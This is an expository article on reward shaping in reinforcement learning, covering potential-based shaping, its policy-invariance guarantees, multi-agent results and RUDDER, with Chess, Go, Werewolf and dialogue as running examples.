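# The limits of reward shaping in Go, Chess and dialogue games

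## What reward shaping is, and the claim about its limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. After the program acts, it receives a reward, a number that rates the result, and it changes its behavior to collect more reward later. In reward shaping, the designer tries to speed up learning by adding extra rewards along the way, so that the program finds out sooner whether it is making progress. This can work well where progress is easy to see, as when a robot covers distance or a game character picks up a key. In Chess, Go and conversation, a good move or remark may pay off only much later, or not at all, and it is far less clear what the extra rewards should be for.

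### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

A program moving through a small maze illustrates the basic terms. The program is called the agent. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the square the agent stands on. At each step the agent picks an action, a move north, south, east or west, which leads to a new state and brings a reward. The reward is 1 for the move that reaches the exit and 0 for every other move. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and it learns by changing that rule. An episode is one run through the maze, ending at the exit or a time limit.

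The agent tries to maximize its return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma per step. Suppose gamma is 0.9 and the shortest route takes ten moves, with a reward of 1 on the last move. That reward is discounted nine times, so the return from the start is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 0.39. A route two moves longer ends with the same reward, but its return is only about 0.31, so the shorter route is better.

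A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Under the best policy, the square next to the exit has a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on down to 0.39 at the start. This best-policy value function is written V*. An agent that already had V* for the maze could always step to the neighboring square with the highest value. An untrained agent doesn't have V* and must learn the values from the few episodes in which it happens to reach the exit.

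Reaching the exit can take a very long time. *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (Waytowich, Barton et al., 2019) points out that a reward of zero typically leads to no change in the policy, so an agent may wander at random for a considerable time before it receives any feedback it can use. When an episode does succeed, the agent still has to work out which of its moves earned the reward. If it made 300 moves, a single 1 at the end doesn't show that the left turn at move 12 was decisive or that the forty moves around a dead end were wasted. This is the credit assignment problem, which goes back to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience.

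### Adding a reward

Reward shaping leaves the learning method alone and changes the reward. If R is the task's own reward and F is the extra one, the agent trains on

R' = R + F

where F may depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. In the maze, a designer might set F to 0.05 for every move that shortens the remaining walk to the exit and to −0.05 for every move that lengthens it. The agent now learns something from its very first step.

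In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) states that the agent trains on R + F but its performance is still measured by R alone. Bahrpeyma also reserves the term "shaping" for cases where F is added to R. A designer who substitutes something else for R, such as a score learned from people's preferences between two answers, is replacing the reward rather than shaping it, and the standard guarantees about shaping do not automatically apply. This distinction is harder to maintain in conversation than in a maze, because a conversation may have no R to add F to.

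The clearest successes come from tasks where the extra reward is explicit and local. It is explicit if a simple rule can detect the event that earns it, and local if the event's value is clear from the few steps around it alone. *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (2024) uses the example of a common test environment where the reward is behind a locked door. The agent must go to a key, pick it up, go to the door, unlock it and walk through, and a designer can attach points to each of these subgoals. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) built shaping rewards based on subgoals like these and others based on distance. Their test problems include an open grid where the extra reward tracks the distance to the goal, and a grid where the agent has to collect numbered flags in order. Klassen (2016) walks through these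 problems in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

*Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016) reports similar cases in video games. DQN, a widely used learning algorithm, had done no better than random play on a racing game whose reward came extremely late. With a shaped reward, the agents learned to finish the race in first place after brief training. In another game, the character had to travel to the right. DQN learned to do this without shaping, because the coins and enemies that gave points tended to lie in that direction, but training took much longer.

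Extra rewards can also keep an agent from doing its task. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. For any F, Bahrpeyma therefore asks separately whether the best policy under R' is still the best under R, and whether R' is easier to learn from. Ng and his coauthors answered the first question for one family of rewards, in which F is the discounted change in some measure of progress, but there is much less theory on the second.

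An added reward can make agents learn worse even when it doesn't change which policy is best. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sent the agent back, but the path stayed the same, so an agent with memory could learn it within the episode. With a reward for success alone, agents built on five kinds of neural network with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 percent of test episodes. Adding a reward of 0.1 for each step of real progress along the path raised this to between 26 and 75 percent, depending on the network. When the added reward came just as often but only for stepping back onto squares the agent already knew, success fell to between 2 and 7 percent. The rewards for familiar squares were 128 times smaller than those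 for progress, which complicates the comparison, but their size alone cannot explain why agents did worse with them than with no added reward. With a tiny penalty for stepping off the path, agents never succeeded, because they settled into policies that avoided exploring. Neither the reward for familiar squares nor the penalty changed which policy was best. In these experiments, frequent feedback helped only when it marked something the task required.

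### Four properties a reward can have

Discussions of hard reward problems tend to conflate sparse rewards with delayed ones. A sparse reward is zero at almost every step, while a delayed reward arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. The maze reward is both, but a reward can be one without the other. If an agent tries a thousand doors and only one hides a prize, the reward is sparse but not delayed, because the agent learns the result of each attempt immediately. An agent might also pick up a key in one room, collect fruit for points at every step through the next room, and only then reach the door that the key opens. The reward for picking up the key is then delayed, even though the agent earns frequent rewards along the way.

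A context-dependent reward is a reward for an event whose effect on the final result depends on the rest of the situation. Picking up the key is a mild example, since Pignatelli and colleagues observe that it means nothing unless the agent goes on to open the door. The dependence is much stronger in Chess, where taking a piece can win or lose the game. A heuristic reward is one that the designer bases on an estimate of progress rather than on the rules that define success. Straight-line distance to the exit is a heuristic in a maze, because an exit two squares away behind a wall may take thirty moves to reach.

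The reward that comes with the task, R, is usually sparse and delayed, while the reward a designer would like to add, F, usually depends on context and relies on a heuristic. In Chess, for example, the rules define a win, but a bonus for capturing a knight is a context-dependent heuristic. The table classifies six environments with this difference in mind. The fifth, Werewolf, is a party game in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out.

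| Environment | The task's own reward (R) | Is R sparse? | How long is the delay? | Does the worth of intermediate events depend on context? | Would an extra reward (F) be heuristic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 at the exit | Yes | The length of the walk | Hardly | Not if it uses true walking distance |
| Atari game with a score | Points during play | In most games, no | Usually short | Somewhat | Often unnecessary, since the score tracks progress |
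| Chess | Win, draw or loss | Yes | Dozens of moves | Strongly | Yes, for instance a count of pieces |
| Go | Win or loss | Yes | Often 200 moves or more | Strongly | Yes, for instance an estimate of territory |
| Werewolf | Win or loss for the team | Yes | Several rounds of talk and voting | Strongly | Yes, for instance a guess at whom the others trust |
| Free conversation | None in the rules; at most a rating | Yes | Up to the whole conversation | Strongly | Yes, and the rating itself is an estimate |

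Games in the same row can differ in how often they give rewards. Waytowich and colleagues note that in many Atari games the score is a dense reward, meaning it gives information at nearly every step. They contrast these with *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that the trained agent played significantly worse than a person.

Two-player games can also have local rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fighting game in which standard algorithms could not learn to play well from wins and losses alone. The researchers added a reward based on damage dealt and taken, and chose it so that a policy that wins more often also earns more shaped reward on average. Hit points, which have no equivalent in Chess or Go, make this possible. They appear on the screen, and a fighter who loses all of them loses the round.

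Free conversation differs from everything above it in the table because even its final reward is doubtful, whereas in Chess only the intermediate rewards are. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in the same terms as the maze: the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the reward is typically zero until the response is complete. In mathematics or programming, a checker can then supply a trustworthy final reward. Yang and colleagues note that creative work has no clean signal of this kind and that human raters disagree substantially about it. The same must hold for much ordinary conversation.

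### Two versions of the claim

Cases like the key and the race suggest that shaping works when rewards are explicit and local, and offers little when they are delayed, depend on context or rest on a heuristic. The point about delay is at odds with the usual reasons for shaping. *Yahtzee* (2026), a study of learning methods for the dice game, presents shaping as a remedy for games whose rewards are sparse, delayed or hard to reach. Delay is then a reason to try shaping, so any special difficulty in Chess or Go would have to come from something else, most plausibly the lack of intermediate events with a reliable value.

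The claim also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that shaping cannot help in Chess, Go, hidden-role games such as Werewolf, or free conversation, because any reward for an intermediate event would be wrong in too many situations. An agent trained with it would learn no faster and play no better than one trained on the final result alone. The weak version is that shaping could help in all of these, but nobody can easily write a good shaping reward for them.

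The weak version of the claim has some support even before any experiment in these games. *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* warns that a good shaping function often requires deep knowledge of the task, which may be unavailable or hard to put into code. Waytowich and colleagues add that the person doing the shaping commonly needs to know how the agent works and have access to its program. An early attempt in dialogue ran into a related problem. According to *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Ferreira and Lefèvre derived an extra reward from users' social cues in 2013, using hand-picked features such as the number of required details the system had obtained. The dense reward was useful, but features chosen by hand for one kind of dialogue do not scale to others.

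Much of the evidence people might cite in this dispute doesn't help decide between the two versions of the claim. Programs such as AlphaZero mastered Chess and Go by learning only from the results of games, which shows that shaping is unnecessary there but not that it would have been unhelpful. A failed experiment with a hand-written bonus for captures also settles little, because we would expect it to fail under either version.

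A more informative experiment would ignore the resources needed to obtain the shaping reward. It would compare two identical untrained Chess programs, one that learns only from wins, draws and losses, and one that also receives a shaping reward from the best source available, such as the judgments of a program that already plays superbly. If the shaping reward brought no gain, the strong version would be much more plausible. A clear gain would refute the strong version for Chess but not the weak version, because the reward depends on a program that has already mastered the game. Testing the weak version would require a useful reward from a source that needs few resources, perhaps a language model that has been trained on a great deal of commentary. The experimenters would have to weigh the expert's hours and the computing time against the training saved. The results could differ from one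 game to the next. The comparison is harder to run in free conversation, since the experimenters must first agree on what counts as a better conversation.

The timing of a comparison also matters, because an agent can learn faster without ending up stronger. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's general. An earlier agent trained with shaping won 71.9 percent of its games against an unshaped one. The newer agent reached superhuman play with a reward based only on wins and losses, in games that averaged about 730 turns. Its developers also ran a smaller comparison, with four training runs for each kind of reward. After 24 hours, the shaped runs led by an average of 150 Elo points, a gap that predicts winning about 70 percent of games. After 48 hours, the lead was down to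 90 points, or about 63 percent, and the best unshaped run rated above two of the four shaped ones. The developers suspect that the gap would shrink further with more training, but they did not run the comparison long enough to test this.

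## Potential-based shaping: what it guarantees and what it cannot supply

The simulated cyclist rode in circles because the extra reward added up to a net gain on each loop. Klassen reduces the problem to a short line of states with a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal. One move forward and one move back then bring a net gain of 1, so without discounting the agent earns more by moving back and forth forever than by finishing. The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 points for each move away from the goal. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

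Potential-based shaping is the general form of this cure. The designer chooses a potential function Φ (the Greek letter phi), which gives each state a number meant to measure progress. For a move from state s to state s', the extra reward is

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor gamma. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that when F has this form, every best policy for the shaped task is also a best policy for the original task, and vice versa. This is policy invariance. It holds for any Φ, including a foolish one, and the designer doesn't need to know how the environment works.

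### Why the extra rewards cancel

Consider an episode of three moves that passes through the states s0, s1, s2 and s3. With discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)]

The term γΦ(s1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s2). Both cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s3) − Φ(s0). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because a long expression collapses to its two ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the general case for an episode of N moves. If U is the return from the task's own rewards and U' is the return with shaping, then

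U' = U + γ^N Φ(sN) − Φ(s0)

If the potential of the final state is zero, the middle term disappears and U' = U − Φ(s0). The agent can't influence Φ(s0), because it hasn't acted yet. Shaping therefore changes the return of every episode from s0 by the same amount, and whichever policy had the highest expected return before still has it. In a task that never ends, γ^N shrinks toward zero if γ is below 1, so the middle term also vanishes as long as the potential is bounded.

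By the same calculation, shaping lowers the value of any state s by exactly Φ(s) under every policy. Klassen points out that shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best possible return in the shaped task also falls 0.05 short in the original.

Potential-based shaping mainly changes when the agent receives reward, rather than how much it receives in total. It gives the agent extra reward for early progress, then subtracts that reward if the agent loses the progress or when the episode ends.

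### The potential at the end of an episode

The need to cancel the potential at the end of an episode is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example in which an agent in a state with zero potential must choose between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without this step, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the worthless first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. In practice, γ is nearly always far higher.

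Setting the potential of the final state to zero solves the problem. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move, but that doesn't work, because the same misleading difference can occur in the states just before the end. The zero-potential rule also applies when a time limit ends an episode, whatever state the agent is in, though that state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

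In Chess, suppose a win is worth 1 and a draw 0, and a designer sets the potential to 0.1 for each pawn's worth of extra material. If the potential still counted in the final position, an agent that drew while a queen ahead, which is worth nine pawns, would keep nearly 0.9 points, almost as much as for a win. With a final potential of zero, the agent loses those 0.9 points on the last move. This protects the best policy but brings back some of the original difficulty, because the correction may arrive dozens of moves after the agent took the queen and gave up a winning position, and the agent still has to work out which move led to the draw.

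### Whether other rewards can be safe

Ng and his coauthors also proved a converse: if F is not potential-based, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use a construction with three states. An agent in s1 can go straight to s3, where the task ends, or take a detour through s2. If F is not a difference of potentials, there are three states for which the two routes bring different amounts of extra reward. If the detour brings 0.2 more, for example, the task's own reward can be set to 0.1 for the direct route and nothing for the detour. The direct route is then better without shaping, but shaping makes the detour better by 0.1.

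The converse applies only to a designer who needs F to be safe in every possible task, and the counterexample may look nothing like the task at hand. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Ng and his coauthors also made an assumption about the possible transitions between states, which Jenner and colleagues relaxed in 2022. A designer who knows the rules of one task has more freedom. Grześ notes that in a task without an end, F does no harm if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that every nontrivial environment has shaping rewards that preserve the best policies without being potential-based. A bonus for some event in Chess might therefore be safe even if it isn't potential-based, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

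### Games with several players

So far we have considered one agent in an environment that doesn't learn. In a game, the best policy depends on what the other players do, so theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. The proof uses the telescoping sum again. If every other player's policy stays fixed, shaping shifts all of one player's returns from a given start by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policies are best for that player. Lu and colleagues independently proved the same result with a separate potential for each player, and also proved the converse.

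A game can have several equilibria, however, and shaping can affect which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two agents in a game where the first agent's opening move chose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option always gave a reward of 9. The risky option gave 10 if both agents then chose the same action and −10 if they didn't. The researchers trained each kind of agent in 100 runs of 100,000 episodes.

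Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the payoff of 10 in 72 percent of cases. With a potential that favored coordination, they always did, and after 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to coordinate than unshaped agents ever became. A third pair received a bad potential, which was highest in the state that followed a failure to coordinate. These agents never settled on that failure, because it was not an equilibrium, but they never learned to coordinate either, and always ended up with the safe payoff of 9. The bad potential also made them settle sooner, after about 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping. When the researchers instead gave a plain bonus for entering the bad state, with no penalty for leaving it, the agents learned to fail to coordinate.

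The condition on final states matters here too. Grześ shows that if the same game stops after two moves and the bad state keeps a large potential, failing to coordinate becomes a new equilibrium.

Chess and Go are zero-sum, and Lu and colleagues note that all equilibria in such games have the same expected payoff. A potential therefore can't steer the two players toward an equilibrium that is worse for both. If the designer also makes each player's potential the negative of the other's, the shaped game remains zero-sum. Werewolf is closer to the experiment, because players on the same team need to coordinate and could settle on a poor way of doing so. Players also have incomplete information. Devlin and Kudenko expect their proof to extend to potentials based on what an agent observes, but they warn that an unsuitable potential might then prevent the agents from converging.

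### The ideal potential

The theorem allows any potential, so the designer has to choose one. Ng and his coauthors suggested V*, the value of each state under the best policy. A chain of five states, s0 to s4, shows why. The agent can move one state forward or back, and the only reward is 1 for entering s4, which ends the episode. With gamma at 0.9, the values of s0 to s3 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The value of s4 is 0 because no reward follows it. The table gives the shaped reward for each move when Φ = V*.

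| Move | Task's own reward | γΦ(next) − Φ(present) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0 | 0 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| s2 to s3 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| s3 to s4 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| s1 to s0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.154 | −0.154 |
| s2 to s1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |
| s3 to s2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

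Every correct move earns exactly 0, and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward. In the original task, the agent had to connect a reward at s4 with its choice at s0. Now it only has to choose the move with the highest immediate reward. Lu and colleagues derive the same result for games. When each player's potential is their own equilibrium value, the expected immediate reward is enough to rank the actions.

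We can also check the telescoping sum on this chain. Suppose the agent goes from s0 to s1, back to s0, and then straight to the end. This takes six moves, so its original return is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.590. With shaping, its only nonzero reward is −0.154 on the second move, which discounting reduces to −0.139. That equals 0.590 minus 0.729, as the formula requires.

With V* as the potential, neither delay nor context is an obstacle any longer. The potential depends on the whole state, so capturing a knight earns nothing if it merely preserves a won position and incurs a penalty if it gives up the win. A shaping reward that is right in every position therefore exists, which is a serious problem for the strong version of the claim about Chess and Go, that any reward for an intermediate event must be wrong too often to help.

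But the ideal potential, V*, is itself the solution to the task, so anyone who had it for Chess could already play perfectly and would have little reason to train an agent. Lu and colleagues observe that a designer can't compute it without a full model of the environment. In Chess the rules provide that model, but the calculation is still enormous. The weak version of the claim therefore survives, because it concerns where a good shaping reward would come from. V* would also leave out some things a Chess player cares about. If a position is a draw with best play, every move that keeps the draw earns 0, however easy it makes the opponent's task. Free conversation may have no task reward at all, in which case there is no V* to approximate.

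In practice the designer has to estimate V*, which is easy in some tasks. Klassen describes how Ng and his coauthors did it for an open grid where every step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction at least 80 percent of the time. They divided the walking distance to the goal by 0.8 and negated the result, so a square 8 steps from the goal had a potential of −10. They also tried half that potential. In the grid with numbered flags, they estimated V* from the number of flags the agent had already collected. Both estimates use a measure of progress that is easy to read off the grid, and Chess and Go have no measure that simple. A designer could instead obtain a potential from a strong program or a language model's judgments, and how well it worked would depend on how closely it matched V*.

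### A safe potential can still slow learning

Policy invariance does not guarantee that an agent will find a best policy quickly. In the chain, for example, a designer might get the sign wrong and use −V* as the potential. The step back from s1 to s0 then earns 0.154, while the correct steps from s0 to s3 earn nothing, which encourages a new agent to retreat. The theorem still holds, because the last step to s4 now earns 2. Walking straight there from s0 gives a return of 1.458, and bouncing between s0 and s1 forever gives 0.729. The difference is 0.729, as in the original task, but the agent cannot discover this until it reaches s4.

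*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. After each move, the agent shifts that move's Q-value part of the way toward the reward it received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. The first agent receives potential-based shaping. The second receives none, but its initial Q-values for every action in state s are the first agent's plus Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both agents have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts throughout training.

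If the shaped agent in the chain starts with all its Q-values at zero and steps back from s1 to s0, its reward is −0.154, so its estimate for that move was too high by 0.154. The other agent starts with Q-values of 0.81 in s1 and 0.729 in s0. It receives no reward for the step, and the discounted value of s0 is 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656, so its estimate of 0.81 was also too high by 0.154. The two agents' Q-values differ by the same amount for every action in a state, which doesn't affect which action ranks highest, so the agents also behave alike under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents learning together.

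The potential is therefore equivalent to a set of first guesses, which the agent revises as it plays. How quickly it learns depends on how good those guesses are, and Wiewiora warns that guesses that are too low can leave an agent searching for a very long time before it finds the goal. For a small task, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial Q-values directly and leaving the rewards alone. In Chess or Go, a neural network has to estimate the values of far more positions than a table could hold. Setting the initial values directly is much harder there, and shaping may be the more practical way to supply the same information.

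Shaping adds the potential to the agent's initial Q-values, so even V* can fail. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid with V* as the potential. When all its Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not learned to reach the goal reliably after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become consistent. Starting them slightly below 0 removed that delay.

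The explanation is that the starting values determine whether the agent's estimate of a move rises or falls after it first tries that move. With V* as the potential, the best moves earn 0 and all others earn less. If the starting values are high, even the best moves' estimates fall, and the agent goes on trying everything else. If they are very low, the estimate for the first mediocre move it tries rises, so the agent repeats that move. Müller and Kudenko show that a first experience raises the estimate for an ordinary move only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value. In the chain, a starting value of −1 puts this threshold at −0.1, between the correct moves at 0 and the mistakes at −0.154 or lower. A starting value of −2 puts it at −0.2, so trying any mistake in the table for the first time raises its estimate.

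Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This shifts all the shaped rewards before the final step by the same amount, so the designer can move them to the right side of the threshold without changing the initial Q-values. But final states must keep a potential of zero, so the constant also changes the reward for ending an episode. Depending on the sign of the shift, the agent may at first rush toward any ending or avoid them all. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable when episodes are short or when the differences between endings matter. The second condition applies to Chess and Go, where only the result of the game counts.

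Discounting also distorts the shaping reward by penalizing some small improvements. With gamma at 0.99, a move that improves the potential from 0.500 to 0.504 earns 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.500, or about −0.001. Müller and Kudenko show that any potential with a continuous range of values produces such errors for small enough changes. Negative potentials have the opposite fault and reward small losses. The telescoping sum guarantees that these errors cancel over the whole episode, but an agent at the start of training learns from individual moves. A program that evaluates Chess positions typically produces many such small changes, so a designer who used its evaluations as a potential would have to keep gamma at or very near 1.

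### Methods that learn a policy directly

Many current systems, including most language models that developers train by reinforcement learning, use policy-gradient methods. These need no Q-values. The program samples episodes and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, examined what potential-based shaping does to these adjustments. For an action a in state s followed by a return G, the adjustment without shaping is

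ψ(s, a) × G

where ψ(s, a) is the change to the policy that makes action a more likely. With shaping it is ψ(s, a) × (G − Φ(s)), because the potential lowers the return after s by the same amount whichever action the agent chose. The probabilities of all actions must always add up to 1, so the average of ψ(s, a) over the policy's own choices is zero. On average, then, the term with Φ(s) contributes nothing. The expected update is exactly the same with shaping as without it.

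Shaping can increase or decrease how much individual updates scatter around that average. Gupta and colleagues show that the scatter can grow when the potential is far higher than the returns the agent gets, and they mention V* with a poor early policy as a likely case. Suppose a position is worth 0.9 with best play, but a beginner goes on to score 0.1 from it whichever move it makes next. Each update is multiplied by 0.1 without shaping and by −0.8 with V* as the potential. The updates still average to zero, but shaping makes each one eight times as large, so their variance is 64 times as high. The beginner would do better with a potential close to the returns it currently gets, whereas V* is ideal for a Q-learning agent with suitable starting values.

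This result assumes that the program adds up actual rewards to the end of the episode. Many policy-gradient systems stop earlier and use a learned value estimate for the rest. A good potential can help these systems while the estimate is still poor, by making up for its errors. With complete returns, potential-based shaping can make the updates steadier or noisier, but it can't improve their average direction.

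### Attempts to use arbitrary advice

People often give advice, such as a bonus for a particular kind of move, that has no obvious potential behind it. Researchers have tried several ways to use such advice without losing the guarantee. One is to let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, but then the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Another is to let the potential change during training, and Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* showed that this is compatible with policy invariance. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the two by learning a potential during training whose differences imitate any bonus an adviser provides. They argued that this preserves the best policy if the potential starts at zero.

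Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. After the intermediate terms cancel, the remaining term is the current potential, not its initial value of zero. Once training is under way, that potential depends on the action, so bad advice can change which action the agent prefers. Their correction restores the guarantee, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning. They also proposed a simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, which lets advice influence the agent's choices early in training and gradually reduces that influence to zero. In their experiments with this method on simple tasks, good advice sped up learning and bad advice did no lasting harm.

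Forbes and colleagues tested this and other methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are very rare. Their shaping reward was a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. None of the earlier methods that preserve the best policy did better than adding the bonus directly and accepting the risk of changing that policy. One of those methods adds bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all on the last step. Because the last step is discounted more than the earlier ones, the deduction has to be larger than the original bonus. With gamma at 0.99, a bonus of 1 point requires a deduction of about 152 points 500 steps later, which may help explain why the method performs poorly in long episodes.

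Forbes and colleagues propose a method that changes the bonus only when it would make the agent prefer an action that the task's own rewards do not favor, or reject one that they do favor. This allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping with a fixed potential rules out. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method improved on the plain bonus. But it relies on the agent's current value estimates to determine which actions the task's own rewards favor, and those estimates are least reliable early in training.

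## Delayed reward: what delay costs and what shaping recovers

A reward given only for the final result is usually both delayed and sparse. It may also be hard to reach, because an agent that starts by playing at random may hardly ever earn it and so have little to learn from. People often call all three problems "delay".

In Go, the reward comes late and rarely, but even an untrained program can get it. Two programs that place stones at random can still finish a game, and one of them wins under the scoring rules, so an untrained program wins about half its games against a copy of itself. Learning is harder to start in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's general. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, an untrained agent on a full-size map rarely finds the opponent's general, and neither player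 gets any reward if the game reaches 2,048 turns.

An agent that rarely gets a reward can play more games, and one that never gets a reward can start its games closer to the goal. If rewards come late, the agent needs a better way to divide credit among its actions. A shaping reward can help with all three problems at once, so a successful shaping experiment doesn't by itself show which one was limiting the agent.

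### What delay does to learning

Q-learning is one of the temporal-difference methods, which adjust the estimate for each state toward the reward plus the estimate for the next state. The effect of a reward therefore spreads backward one step at a time. Suppose an agent passes through the same long chain of states in every episode, with a reward of 1 at the end and no discounting, and moves each estimate a tenth of the way toward its target. After the first episode, the estimate for the last state before the end is 0.1 and the rest are still 0. After the second, the estimate for the state before that one is 0.01. The estimate for the last state passes half its true value after 7 episodes. This takes nearly 100 episodes for a state ten moves from the end, and about 1,000 for a state a hundred moves from the end.

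In this chain, learning time grows in proportion to the delay. But the chain is an easy case, because every episode visits every state. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) states that the number of updates a temporal-difference method needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps the reward is delayed.

Monte Carlo methods avoid this by waiting for the end of the episode and crediting every move with the whole return that followed. The first move's estimated value changes as soon as the game ends, but the return also depends on hundreds of later moves and mistakes, which can push the result either way. Suppose one opening move leads to a win in 51 percent of games and another in 50 percent. The agent would have to play each about 20,000 times before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

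Many current systems mix the two approaches with a method called generalized advantage estimation. In a game without discounting, this method credits a move with the change it caused in the agent's estimate of the position, plus the changes over the following moves, each weighted by a further factor of λ (lambda). If λ is 0, only the immediate change counts, and if λ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the final result minus the estimate before the move. The superhuman Generals.io agent used a λ of 0.9, so a change 22 turns later counted for about a tenth as much as an immediate one. Its games were so long that the credit for most moves came almost entirely from the agent's own estimates, which were learned from results.

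### Moving the reward to the moves that earned it

RUDDER addresses delay by dividing an episode's return among its steps after the episode has finished. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it, to predict the final return after each step from what has happened so far. The change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step.

Suppose an agent picks up a key, wanders through a second room and then opens a door for a reward of 1. The network might predict a return of 0.1 at the start, 0.6 once the agent has the key, and 1 when the door opens. The new reward at each step is the change in the prediction, which gives 0.1 at the start, 0.5 for the key, 0 for the wandering and 0.4 for the door. These still add up to 1. If the last prediction is wrong, a correction at the end makes up the difference, so every episode keeps its original return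 and the best policies stay the same.

With perfect predictions, the expected reward for a step would be

q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where q is the expected return, in the original task, from taking an action in a state and then following the current policy. The expected total of all later rewards would be zero after every step, so the agent could judge a move by averaging the reward it brings immediately.

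RUDDER uses the same telescoping sum as potential-based shaping, and setting the potential to V* also removes the delay. But RUDDER learns its measure of progress from the agent's episodes and revises it during training. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that learning can still be exponentially slow with a fixed potential.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested this on a 15-by-15 grid where the agent made 20 moves but only the first two mattered. Going up and then right lost 50 points at once and gained 150 at the end, while any other opening gained 50 points at once and nothing later. In 100 trials, RUDDER learned the better opening far sooner than temporal-difference methods and several forms of potential-based shaping, and its advantage grew with the delay. The potentials came from RUDDER's own redistribution of the reward, so they were not obviously a poor choice, but the researchers designed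 the task to expose a weakness in potential-based shaping.

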